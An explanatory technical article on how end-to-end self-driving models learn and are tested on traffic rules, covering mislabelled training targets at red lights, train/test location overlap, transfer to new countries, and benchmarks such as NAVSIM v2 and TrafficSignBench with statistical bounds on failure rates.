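Suppose a light turns green at 10.0 seconds, the driver sets off half a second later, and each frame's target is the car's path over the next two seconds. In every frame between 8.5 and 10.0 seconds, the light is red but the target path moves forward. At ten frames a second, that makes 15 examples of setting off at a red light, although the driver obeyed the law throughout. Earlier frames look the same, but their targets stay still.

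If the driver accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the targets in those 15 frames end 0.75 metres ahead on average. The frames make up only 5% of a 30-second wait, so a network trained on squared error would plan to creep forward about 4 centimetres. But the Qualcomm method described earlier gives extra weight to clips in which a stationary car is about to accelerate. If those frames counted 15 times as much, the planned creep would grow to about 33 centimetres, so weighting meant to help cars restart could also teach them to start too early.

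Chang, Kim and colleagues, in *Event-Aware Relabeling for Addressing Future Leakage in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, correct such targets automatically:

1. A program finds the traffic light that the car is facing, using the light's position and the car's heading, and notes when it changes from red or yellow to green.
2. Where the light is uncertain, the program looks for a stationary car that switches from sustained braking to acceleration.
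3. It goes back over a fixed period before that moment.
4. If the driver was holding the car still in that period, it replaces the target paths with the car's current position and the target actions with full braking.

They trained a model with and without these corrections on about 2.6 million frames from MORAI, a simulator that reproduces Korean roads. Both versions then drove ten routes three times each. With the corrections, the average driving score rose from 72.99 to 87.18 out of 100. This is a gain of about 14 points, or 19%, though Chang and colleagues report it as about 14%. In their examples, the original model sometimes tried to accelerate while the light was still red, and the corrected one stayed still.

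All ten routes improved, which makes the result more convincing, but the pattern of gains doesn't clearly support the explanation. The three routes listed as testing obedience to traffic lights gained about 12 points on average, while the other seven gained about 15. The roundabout route gained 25. Cars also stop and start on roundabouts, so corrected targets may have helped there too. Counts of red-light violations before and after the corrections would show how much obedience to lights improved, but the paper gives only the combined score.

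The second detection method could also introduce a fault, because it marks when the driver set off, not when it became possible to go. If the light turned green a second before the driver set off, the program could label that second "full braking" and teach the car to hesitate at a green light.

Future events also affect targets on the way to a junction. Jaeger and colleagues found that TransFuser slowed down as it approached a green light because its output averaged the possibilities that the light would stay green or turn red. This caution seems to have been useful. When they had the model predict the demonstrator's target speed instead and always use the most likely value, collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Using the probability-weighted average of the speeds lowered the rate to 0.83.

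### What it costs to hide an input

Masking the dashboard does no harm because a driver doesn't need the brake lamp, but removing speed and past motion would take away information the model needs. Codevilla and colleagues gave their network the car's speed because without it the network couldn't learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. A single image also can't show whether a pedestrian is walking toward the road or standing still.

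In Wen and colleagues' experiments, robots that received only the current reading could not copy their last action, but they did worse on five of the six tasks than robots that also received earlier readings. The running robot scored −38 with one reading and 820 with two. Randomly hiding parts of the history during training also gave worse results on five of the six tasks than leaving the history in.

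The planner in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) receives the car's current state, including speed, steering angle and acceleration, but not its history. Removing the history takes away the planner's easiest way to continue a past movement, but acceleration can still indicate braking, as a brake lamp does, because a car that is slowing sharply is probably braking.

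How a model learns may matter more than which inputs it receives. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports closed-loop scores for planners with and without information about the car's own motion:

| Planner and training | Without the car's motion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, behaviour cloning | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| Transformer, behaviour cloning | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| Small network, closed-loop reinforcement learning | 78.8 | 90.4 |

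The speed signal made both cloned planners worse but improved the planner that practised driving in closed-loop training. This fits the explanation that repeating its own mistakes doesn't help a planner when training includes the consequences. It is also a reason to try closed-loop training before removing the speed signal.

### How to find these faults before training

A data collector can look for most of these faults by running a few small programs on the recordings, which takes much less compute than training the full model.

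To check whether a model could do well by copying the car's recent motion, the collector can measure how closely three simple predictors match the recordings: repeating the last action, continuing straight at the current speed, and a small network that receives only the car's motion. The results should cover the whole dataset and, separately, the seconds when a driver brakes for a light or sign or sets off again. If the network without cameras does well even in those seconds, the recordings do little to train a larger model to use the light. The collector can also train another small network to tell from the images whether the brake is already on, which would reveal a visible brake lamp or a less obvious cue, such as the front of the car dipping.

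The number of departures is a better measure of training data for restarting after a stop than the number of hours. A thousand waits of 30 seconds contain 300,000 stationary readings but only 1,000 departures. Keeping just the last three seconds of each wait reduces the stationary readings to 30,000 without losing a departure. The collector should also check how many cars set off with no car ahead. If a car ahead nearly always moves first, the network can learn to follow that car instead of responding to the light. Clips in which the light turns green but the driver waits for a pedestrian are also valuable, because they help keep the network from relying on the light alone.

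For target points, a program can measure how far a straight line from the car to the next point strays from the recorded path. If the two nearly always match, the data need more bends with the next point far beyond them. It would also help to vary the distance between points and include recordings that start away from the lane centre.

To find targets that include movement from after the light turns green, the collector can list every frame in which the car is stopped, its lane has a red light, and the target path moves forward. Some of these frames will come from lawful turns on red and others from real violations. If the rest cluster in the last second or two before the light turns green, their targets need correcting. The collector should also check how much of the training signal such frames supply after any reweighting.

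## Does a rule learnt on one set of roads hold on others?

A network can also learn to stop at a particular place rather than at stop signs in general. Suppose a fleet records 500 stops at one stop sign. Every clip shows both the sign and the petrol station on the corner, so either one predicts the stops equally well. A network that relies on the petrol station will stop correctly at this corner but may drive past a stop sign in the next town. This is overfitting, which means learning details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Recordings of 500 different stop signs would help both to prevent the problem and to detect it, whereas more clips or tests from the same corner would do neither.

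### When the test streets are the training streets

Public datasets often use the same streets for training and testing. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the first version of NAVSIM lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They divided the dataset's four cities into regions and put each region entirely in the training, validation or test set, which cut the overlap to 0.2%.

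They then trained each model twice, once on the original division and once on the division by place, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. However, the version trained on the original division had often seen the same place in another drive.

| Model | Original division | Division by place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | −6.1 |
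| LTF | 81.02 | 77.19 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | −3.4 |
| Small network without cameras | 64.34 | 62.82 | −1.5 |

The network without cameras can't recognise a place, so its 1.5-point loss is a rough estimate of the effect of changing the training data alone. The rest of the loss is mostly at places where a training drive in the original split had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. There, the DiffusionDrive version trained on the split by place scored 6.9 points lower than the version trained on the original split, compared with 0.7 points lower elsewhere.

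DiffusionDrive and LTF also learn to draw a map of their surroundings. After training on the original division, DiffusionDrive mapped road hidden from all its cameras almost as accurately as visible road (0.65 against 0.66, where 1 is perfect). When Poh and colleagues removed the map-drawing task from training, the gap in driving scores remained.

A developer could easily miss this loss. The two versions of LTF scored 80.7 and 80.4 when each was evaluated on its own test, as it would be on a leaderboard. The two tests cover different streets, so their difficulty can differ enough to hide the loss.

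Researchers who build maps from camera images had found this problem earlier. *StreamMapNet* (2023) reports that more than 85% of the locations in the nuScenes validation set also appear in its training set. When *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) divided nuScenes by location, the accuracy of map-drawing networks fell by an average of more than 35 points out of 100. Poh and colleagues used that division to test SparseDrive, a planner that also draws a map. Its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%, and its average path error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres.

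These scores don't include traffic lights or signs. They show that models memorise where the road goes, which makes it plausible that they also memorise where cars stop, but nobody measured that here.

### Evidence against memorised places

*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026), by contrast, found that removing places from the training data did not lower driving scores there. After Pittsburgh was removed from DrivoR's training data, the model's score on Pittsburgh scenes from the hard NAVSIM test rose from 39.0 to 42.7. In two of CARLA's towns, the driving score was 61.0 with those towns in the training data and 61.2 without them.

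Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and LTF. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities, while the network without cameras lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. The test may explain the disagreement, because the hard test's second stage uses computer-rendered views from positions where no car drove. The model is a less likely explanation, because in the comparison by place DrivoR had a gap of 9.1 points at the Pittsburgh locations that training drives had passed.

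In another experiment, more directly relevant to traffic rules, Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored image features from up to ten earlier drives past the same spot. These features can show the road layout and whether the junction is usually busy, but not the current colour of the light. This version scored 91.1 on the original NAVSIM test, compared with 93.7 for the version with cameras and 72.9 for a version with neither cameras nor stored features.

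On the hard test, the traffic-light results were:

| Planner | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR with cameras | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| DrivoR with memories instead | 100% | 98.7% |
| DrivoR with neither | 100% | 99.3% |
| Constant speed and direction | 99.3% | 98.1% |

A planner that can't see the traffic light scores as well on this test as one that can, so a high score isn't evidence that a model obeys traffic lights. In most of the scenes where the version with memories stopped at a red light or a crosswalk, the car was already braking when the test began, and the model only had to keep braking. Bench2Drive is harder to pass by continuing what the car was already doing, because its cars start from a standstill and drive for longer. On Bench2Drive, the version with memories scored 34.7 and the version with cameras scored 61.0.

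### Unseen towns and unfamiliar objects

A model trained in a single town can perform very poorly elsewhere. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares three driving agents trained by reinforcement learning in one CARLA town. In four unseen towns, they completed on average 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8% of their trips. DrivoR did much better in its two unseen towns, perhaps because it had trained on ten others, although its training method was also different.

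*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving models on 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one presents a familiar situation and the other alters one object, layout or behaviour. Across seven models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes. SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. A programmed expert that the team had extended for the new situations completed 95.3% of the altered routes, so most of them were possible to drive.

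The results for stop signs are fairly encouraging. Gerstenecker and colleagues covered signs with snow, stickers and other textures, and three of the four models they examined closely were unaffected. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but its stop-sign offences rose from 6% to 33% of routes because it stopped too far from the line, which the simulator counts as an offence.

Other rules the models learnt depended on irrelevant details. In one CARLA scenario, an emergency vehicle takes the right of way from the model's car. When an ordinary car did the same, SimLingo and a planner called PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions, perhaps because they had learnt to expect this only from emergency vehicles. PlanT 2.0's combined score for steering around roadworks also fell from a perfect 100 to 0 when the team removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, even though the planner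 receives the exact position of every object.

Scores fell most when a model had to do something unfamiliar, such as wait at a fully blocked road. The average drop was 53.6%, compared with 7.2% when a model had to brake for an unfamiliar-looking object or sign. All four models went from nearly perfect scores to zero when a wall, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, blocked the whole road. A developer should therefore vary what drivers have to do in the training data as well as how the scenes look.

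### When the rule itself changes

Both the way a rule is signed and what it requires can change from one country to another. A Japanese stop sign is a red triangle, so a model trained on octagons has to learn a new shape for the same rule. A red light looks much the same in Boston and London, but drivers in Boston can usually turn right on red after stopping, while drivers in London can't turn left on red. Rules for bus lanes and for priority at unmarked junctions also vary by place, and the camera image may not show which rule applies.

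Driving on the other side of the road is the best-studied change. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) fine-tuned a planner (trained an existing one further) on three of the four nuPlan cities and tested it on the fourth. The benefit carried over almost completely between Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas, but only partly to Singapore, where traffic keeps left. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained the driving model SparseDrive only on recordings from Boston. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston and 0.10% to 0.51% across three districts of Singapore. Letting the model adjust itself during the test cut the rate from 0.45% to 0.25% in one district, but only from 0.51% to 0.47% in another.

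In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) moved a driving model from Boston to Singapore and tested it in closed loop. The model receives the positions of nearby cars and lanes instead of camera images. After training it on Boston recordings, they let it practise on a map of Singapore, where copies of it controlled all the cars. Each copy earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.

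| Training | Drives that reached the goal in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Boston recordings | 42% |
| 3,200 Singapore recordings | 55% |
| Boston recordings, then practice on Singapore's map | 87% to 94% |

With practice, the share of drives that failed after leaving the road dropped from 36.0% to 0.9%. In the reverse test, from Singapore to Boston, a model trained only in Singapore kept left on a curve and caused a head-on crash, while the model that had practised on Boston's map kept right.

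This is good evidence that a planner can learn from a map which side to drive on and how the lanes connect. It provides little evidence about other rules, because the reward has no term for red lights, signs or giving way, and each test lasts only nine seconds.

### What companies report

Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end driving models for carmakers, expanded to the United States in October 2024. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve adapted its model with 500 hours of American driving collected over eight weeks. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* says that Wayve first tested the model with no American data, and that after the 500 hours it performed about as well as it did in Britain. UKTN (2025) reports Wayve's claim that the software adapted to American signage and traffic laws.

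All three outlets repeat Wayve's own account, which gives a single level of performance instead of results for each rule. Five hundred hours could be plenty for rules that apply often and too little for rules that rarely apply. In 500 hours, a car that meets a stop sign every two minutes would meet 15,000 of them, but it would meet only ten school buses with their stop arms out if it met one every 50 hours.

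Wayve has since made the broader claim, in a company announcement published by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, that it has driven "zero-shot" in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, meaning that it did not fine-tune the model for a city before driving there. The model may still have seen data from the same country, since its training data came from more than 70 countries. Wayve's slides about the tour also distinguish cities with no training data, such as Varese in Italy, from cities like Seattle, for which partners had supplied a little. Wang and colleagues interpret Wayve's results as evidence that a large model can drive in new cities similar to those in its training data, but think that places with very different traffic still need local demonstrations.

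Waymo also collected driving data in London before its cars drove themselves there. It says that trained local drivers covered tens of thousands of miles, and that its engineers used the data to train the system in a simulated London.

Tesla's 2025 launch in China is a less encouraging example, because drivers there reported traffic fines. Their reports suggest that the system broke local rules, but not how often. It is also unclear from a fine whether the model had never learnt the rule or had missed the sign.

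### Ways to supply a local rule

Local demonstrations have the most practical support, although much of it comes from companies with a commercial interest. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on both Singapore recordings and simulated driving did only modestly better than the one trained in simulation on the map without the recordings. A map can therefore replace most of the recordings for teaching road layout, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local customs are harder to capture this way.

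Adding the country to the model's input takes less work, but the case for it is mostly theoretical. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of clips from two countries of drivers waiting to turn at a red light. In one country, 60% of the drivers turn on red, and in the other none do because the law forbids it. If nothing in the input distinguishes the countries, a model that reproduces the mixture turns on red 30% of the time in both. With a country label, it can learn each country's rate.

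The country label can't help in a country that isn't in the training data, because the network never learned what that label implies. It can also be too coarse. New York City bans right turns on red unless a sign allows them, so a label reading "United States" would be misleading there.

Supplying the rules as text could cover a new country without new recordings. Wang and colleagues describe LLaDA, a 2024 system in which a language model reads the local traffic code and corrects plans that break it. They consider this effective for explicit rules but poorly suited to the details of steering through an unfamiliar junction. Correcting the plan seems safer than adding the text to the driving model's prompt, because edited reasoning texts moved the planned path very little in Manalu and colleagues' tests. The correction still depends on the system detecting the sign or light the rule applies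 to.

### Why a new rule can damage an old one

The weights that make a network turn on red in Boston also help to control what it does at a red light in London. If a developer fine-tunes only on American clips, the training loss no longer penalises mistakes in London. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the loss on the old recordings changes by about

$$
\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{new}},
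$$

where $\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{old}}$ and $\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{new}}$ are the directions in which the weights would have to move to raise the loss on the old and new recordings fastest. If the two directions roughly agree, as they might for smooth braking, learning from the new clips also helps with the old ones. If they point in opposing directions, as they might for turns on red, each step that improves the model in Boston makes it worse in London. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and Xu and colleagues list it among the well-known problems of training end-to-end models.

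The usual remedy is to keep old recordings in the training data, so that the loss continues to penalise the old mistakes. The model also needs some way to tell the two countries apart.

Another remedy is to penalise the new model for departing from the old one. Wang and colleagues did this during practice in Singapore, mainly to keep the driving human-like. But their penalty compares the two models only in situations that arise on the Singapore map, so it does not directly protect habits that matter only in Boston.

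Neither remedy is certain to work, so developers need regression tests, a fixed set of tests repeated after every retraining to check that what used to work still does. Developers should report the results for each rule separately, because an average can hide a decline. If retraining raises the pass rate for turns on red by 6 percentage points, lowers it for stop signs by 2, and leaves 18 other rules unchanged, the average across all 20 rises by 0.2 points. The release then looks like an improvement even though the model handles stop signs worse.

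When a model fails a test, the team needs to find the cause. Xu and colleagues recommend recording which data went into each version of the model, so that engineers can trace a drop in performance to the clips they added or removed. If the team adds recordings of the failed junction to the training set, the next version may pass because it has memorised that junction, so the team also needs to test the same rule on streets it has never used for training.

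## How can a trained model be tested against the rules?

To test each rule separately, researchers need a way to tell whether the model obeyed it. Often they have only a recording of what a human driver did, and path error, the distance between the model's planned path and the recorded one, is a poor measure of legality. Like the training loss, it is about the same whether the car stops just before the line or just past it. If the human driver rolled through a stop sign, a plan that matches the recording exactly has zero error even though it also rolls through the sign.

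Yu and colleagues used their reconstructed Beijing junctions to measure how closely each model's plans matched recorded driving and how well it drove in a simulator. VAD's plans were closer to the recordings than UniAD's, with an average error of 0.89 metres against 1.08. But in the simulator, VAD succeeded in only 22.7% of the scenes that required a stop at a red light, while UniAD succeeded in 100%. Working back from the published percentages gives 5 successes in 22 scenes for VAD and 18 in 18 for UniAD. Four scenes appear to be missing from UniAD's figure, but its success rate would still be 82% if it had failed all four. Success presumably also requires finishing the route, so some of VAD's failures may be collisions or cases where the car stopped correctly but never set off again.

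A recording is more useful when the test checks a particular rule, as Sudhakar and colleagues' red-light overshoot measure does. But that measure leaves out every frame in which the driver ran the light, so it can't show whether the model would copy the offence.

### The second version of NAVSIM

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced version 2 of NAVSIM, which adds some traffic rules to the score:

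$$
\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times DDC\times TLC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,LK+2\,HC+2\,EC}{16}.
$$

The terms for collisions, drivable area, progress and time to collision work much as they did in version 1. *CodeWAM* (2026) and *WA-JEPA* (2026), two papers that test driving models on version 2, explain the others:

- $DDC$ (driving direction) depends on how far the car travels in oncoming lanes within one second. It is 1 for less than 2 metres, 0.5 for 2 to 6 metres, and 0 for 6 metres or more. Driving inside a junction doesn't count.
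- $TLC$ (traffic lights) is 0 if the car crosses a stop line under a red light, and 1 otherwise.
- $LK$ (lane keeping) is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for 2 seconds, again outside junctions.
- $HC$ (history comfort) applies comfort limits to the car's past motion and its plan together.
- $EC$ (extended comfort) checks that plans made at neighbouring moments are consistent.

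The formula has no term for stop signs, speed limits, prohibited turns or giving way. A model that pulls out in front of another car may lose points for a collision or near miss. But the surrounding vehicles now react to the model's car, so they may brake early enough that the model loses no points.

In the first stage of the test, the model plans four seconds of driving from a recorded scene. In the second, it plans again from about a dozen computer-rendered views of places where the car might have ended up, and the views closest to the end of its first plan count most. The final score is the product of the two stage scores.

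This makes the test more like real driving without running a full simulation. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for a single stage. However, Cao and colleagues left traffic lights and lane keeping out of this comparison because their closed-loop simulator doesn't score them. So the result isn't evidence that the traffic-light term predicts how a model behaves at lights.

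The traffic-light score barely separates good planners from bad ones, as the results for planners without cameras showed. On the March 2026 leaderboard, the planner that just holds its speed and direction has a total score of 11.4 out of 100 but scores 99.3% for traffic lights. It failed that check in only about three of the 450 first-stage scenes.

The second stage is not much harder in this respect. Cao and colleagues discard starting points that already break a rule and keep the car's starting speed within 1 metre per second of the human driver's, so a model will seldom meet a red light while going much too fast. The driving-direction term is more informative. The constant-speed planner scores only 70.6% on it in the first stage, and the LTF planner drops from 99.1% on recorded scenes to 84.2% on rendered ones.

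#### Offences that the human driver also committed

Version 2 excuses the model from a penalty if the recorded driver committed the same violation. As *CodeWAM* gives the rule,

$$
\tilde m=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m^{\text{human}}=0,\\ m & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}
$$

where $m$ is the model's score on one term and $m^{\text{human}}$ is the driver's score on the same term.

This exemption is reasonable because the driver may have entered the oncoming lane to get round an obstacle, or the light's recorded colour may be wrong. But if the driver did run the light, a model that copies the offence gets a full score. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the exemption could hide important failures, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

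The formula also has the odd effect of penalising a model for copying a driver's smaller violation but not a larger one, because it excuses only a score of zero. If the driver spent 7 metres in the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry, a model can do the same without penalty. But if the driver needed only 3 metres, the driver's score is 0.5, so the exemption doesn't apply and a model that does the same has its score halved.

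How researchers apply the exemption also affects the scores. *WA-JEPA* lists scores calculated with a corrected version of the exemption separately from older scores, and Cao and colleagues discourage teams from reporting results on unofficial versions of the test. A difference of a point or two between papers may therefore come from the scoring program.

### Bench2Drive's infraction detectors

In Bench2Drive, the model drives short routes in CARLA, each built around one situation. The simulator detects infractions as they happen, such as running a red light or failing to stop at a stop sign. It also controls the traffic lights, so their colour is always available, whereas NAVSIM sometimes has to infer it. The model's earlier decisions affect what it faces later in the route.

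The driving score gives 70 out of 100 to a model that runs one red light and finishes the route, but only 50 to a model that waits lawfully and then gets stuck halfway. The success rate is stricter because any infraction fails the route, but it doesn't show which rule the model broke. *TrafficSignBench* notes that Bench2Drive organises its results mainly by driving ability, not by individual sign.

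Teams should therefore publish the count for each kind of infraction as well as the score. They should also look at some of the recorded offences, since a detector's definition can differ from the law. For example, SimLingo's extra stop-sign offences in the test with altered signs came from stopping too far back.

### Human ratings of difficult scenes

People can judge situations that are hard to program into a check, such as a worker directing traffic through roadworks. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 clips of rare events, including this one. For each clip used in testing, trained raters chose three possible five-second paths and scored them. Each path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters could deduct more when a path had several faults.

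An otherwise good path that breaks one traffic law therefore scores 8, the same as a lawful path that brakes unnecessarily and makes poor progress. A model's path gets its score from the rated paths it resembles. For each rated path, the program calculates

$$
s=s_{\text{rater}}\times 0.1^{\max(r-1,\,0)},\qquad r=\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{along}}}{\tau_{\text{along}}},\frac{\Delta_{\text{side}}}{\tau_{\text{side}}}\right),
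$$

where $s_{\text{rater}}$ is the raters' score, each $\Delta$ is the distance between the two paths along the road or to the side, and each $\tau$ is the distance allowed. It does this at 3 and 5 seconds, takes the best result at each time, and averages the two. The final score can't fall below 4.

The allowances are too wide to check whether a car stops before a stop line. For a rated path that starts at 11 metres per second or more, they are 4 metres along the road after 3 seconds and 7.2 metres after 5 seconds. Suppose the raters gave 10 to a path that stops 1 metre before the line within 3 seconds. A plan that stops 2 metres past the line is 3 metres from the rated stopping point, so it also scores 10.

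The choice of frame also makes the test easier. Raters pick one in which the recorded car has already begun to respond, for instance by braking, so a model that receives the car's recent motion can get a hint of the right decision without understanding the scene.

The ratings still capture something that path error misses. Among 19 sets of results submitted to Waymo's leaderboard, the two measures agreed only roughly, and one model with a very low path error had a much lower rating than most. But the published score combines legality with four other criteria, so it doesn't show how often a model broke the law.

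### Thirty-four signs, one at a time

*TrafficSignBench*, published in September 2026, tests individual signs. Its researchers took 34 signs from the Russian traffic code and wrote a checker for each. Between 84% and 100% of these signs have an equivalent in each of the six other countries they examined. Some signs only end a restriction and others have identical legal effects, which leaves 29 types of scenario in four groups:

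| Group | Scenario types | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 6 | Give way at junctions, roundabouts and crosswalks |
| Speed | 4 | Keep to maximum, minimum and area-wide limits |
| Obstacles | 8 | Go round blocked sections and stay out of bus and bicycle lanes |
| Routing | 11 | Avoid forbidden turns and roads, and follow mandatory directions |

In each scene, the car has a reason to break the rule. At a junction where it must give way, a line of cars on the main road sets off just as the test car arrives. In the routing scenes, the shortest way to the destination goes down a forbidden road, but a longer legal route is available. The scenes use the layout of real Moscow streets, and the researchers separated training maps from test maps before placing the signs. Every scenario type has 20 test maps with 10 variants each, for a total of 5,800 test drives.

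The main measure is the share of drives in which the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. The researchers tested 17 planners: eight existing ones, the same eight with programmed rules that override their actions near a sign, and a version of PlanT 2.0 fine-tuned on successful drives by the planners with added rules. The table shows five of the 17. IDM is a car-following program, and CaRL is a planner trained by reinforcement learning.

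| Planner | Reached destination | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | Average over 29 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 73.7% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| IDM, best variant | 51.8% | 17.4% | 34.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 56.1% | 5.8% | 29.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| PlanT 2.0, fine-tuned | 74.8% | 57.2% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 58.4% | 72.3% |
| CaRL with programmed rules | 81.3% | 80.6% | 95.2% | 87.9% | 68.5% | 80.0% |

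The low scores in the first three rows are less serious than they look, because those planners had no explicit access to the rules and so had little way to detect that a road was closed to them. The fine-tuned planner's results show that demonstrations can teach a planner most of these rules on streets it hasn't driven before, as long as its input identifies the signs. None of the 17 planners used camera images, and the fine-tuned planner received the signs as data, so it couldn't misread them. The results therefore don't show how often a camera-based model disobeys a visible sign.

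The combined measure also understates how often the fine-tuned planner obeys the rules. The planner broke the target rule in 3.4% of drives, but in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign and never reached the destination. With one mandatory-direction sign, it complied in every drive but completed only 36% of them, because it often crashed or left the road on the longer route.

A high driving score did not mean that a planner followed signs well. CaRL had the highest driving score of the eight standard planners but the lowest result for signs. Planners with low collision rates tended to do well overall, but collision rates were almost unrelated to routing results, since a car can drive the wrong way down an empty one-way street without hitting anything. These comparisons cover only nine planners, five of them variants of IDM, so the exact correlations are unreliable.

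### Changing only the sign or the light

A car that complies with a rule may still be relying on a shortcut. To find out whether a traffic light or sign caused the behaviour, a tester can change only that light or sign in the scene and see whether the model's plan changes as the rule requires.

*TrafficSignBench* reran 580 test drives with the fine-tuned planner after removing each sign's identity from the planner's input, leaving the sign as an unlabelled object. The table shows how often the planner obeyed the sign's rule.

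| Group | Sign identified | Sign not identified |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 71.4% | 18.5% |
| Speed | 98.8% | 18.8% |
| Obstacles | 89.4% | 11.9% |
| Routing | 98.2% | 50.9% |
| All | 90.3% | 28.9% |

This is strong evidence that the planner uses the signs. The comparison is necessary because the planner complied about half the time in the routing scenes without information about what the sign was, so the 98.2% alone would overstate what it had learned from signs. At crosswalks, removing the sign made no difference because the road markings and pedestrians were still there. This isn't a fault, since those are good reasons to give way.

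The figures for the unaltered drives are puzzling, however. The planner complied in 90.3% of them, compared with 96.6% in the full test, and in 100% of those at crosswalks, compared with about 81%. *TrafficSignBench* doesn't explain these differences. They are too small to account for a drop of 61 points, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

Removing information can also disturb a planner simply because the input looks unfamiliar. Replacing one valid sign with another avoids this. If a tester changes a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, the planner should slow down, and if they change "no right turn" to "no left turn", it should choose a different road.

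The same method works for traffic lights in a simulator, where a tester can run the same drive up to a junction twice, once with a red light and once with a green one. The pair should count as a pass only if the car stops at the red light and continues through the green, because a car that stops at every junction would pass every red-light run.

Such a test needs some care in its design:

- The car should start at a steady speed, far enough away to stop comfortably, so that its recent motion doesn't give away the answer.
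- Some junctions should have no other traffic, because cars crossing ahead are a reason to stop whatever colour the light is.
- The tester should also change a light that governs a different lane, which should leave the plan almost unchanged.

### Results for each rule and each occasion

A high average can hide a rule that the model always breaks. If a rule applies in a share $q$ of test scenes and the model breaks it in a share $f$ of those, the reported pass rate is

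$$
\text{pass rate}=1-qf.
$$

With $q=0.002$ and $f=1$, the model breaks the rule at every opportunity and still passes 99.8% of scenes. The same formula helps interpret the constant-speed planner's 99.3% on NAVSIM. If a red light required a change of speed in only 2% of the scenes, the planner would have failed in about a third of those scenes.

Averaging over different rules can also hide failures on particular rules. The fine-tuned planner in *TrafficSignBench* obeyed the target sign in 96.6% of all drives, but in only about 81% of those with crosswalks or roundabouts. These two scenario types, out of 29, produced more than a third of its violations. In the Highway Code experiment, a model passed 92.9% of all checks but failed every check on yielding.

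Each result should give the number of occasions on which the rule applied and the number of times the model broke it. Each approach to a light or sign should count as one occasion. Counting video frames gives too much weight to long waits. A car that waits 30 seconds at one red light and runs the next might obey the law in over 99% of frames, even though it ran one of the two lights. Counting miles is no better, because motorway miles add to the total without including any traffic lights.

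It also helps to report how far the car went past the stop line and how many false stops it made. Without the count of false stops, a car that stops everywhere would score well on a test of red lights.

### How many clean encounters are enough?

A model that has never run a red light in testing may simply not have met enough of them. Suppose it has the same probability $p$ of running the light at each encounter, and the encounters are independent. Its chance of getting through $n$ encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that brings this chance down to 5%:

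$$
(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.
$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

To show that a model runs fewer than 1 red light in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. At 20 red lights an hour, that takes 1,500 hours of driving. If the model fails once, the number of encounters needed rises to about 47,000. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each met 20 red lights a day would run 200 red lights daily.

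The tests described above are far too small for this. UniAD succeeded in all 18 red-light scenes, but its failure rate could still be as high as 15%. If a model succeeded in all 200 drives of one scenario type in *TrafficSignBench*, its failure rate for that type could still be as high as 1.5%.

Even that bound is too optimistic, because the 200 drives take place on only 20 maps. If a model handles one variant of a junction correctly, it will probably handle the other nine too. A standard correction for $m$ related trials at each place is

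$$
n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},
$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the results at one place are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the 200 drives would be worth about 36 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise to about 8%. In the extreme case, where neither the model nor the simulator has any randomness, running one scene 30,000 times amounts to a single trial.

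Recorded data have the same problem. Sudhakar and colleagues describe a test set of about 115,000 frames from 16,318 recorded sequences, an average of about seven frames per sequence. Several frames can show the same approach to the same light, so they should not each be counted as a new encounter.

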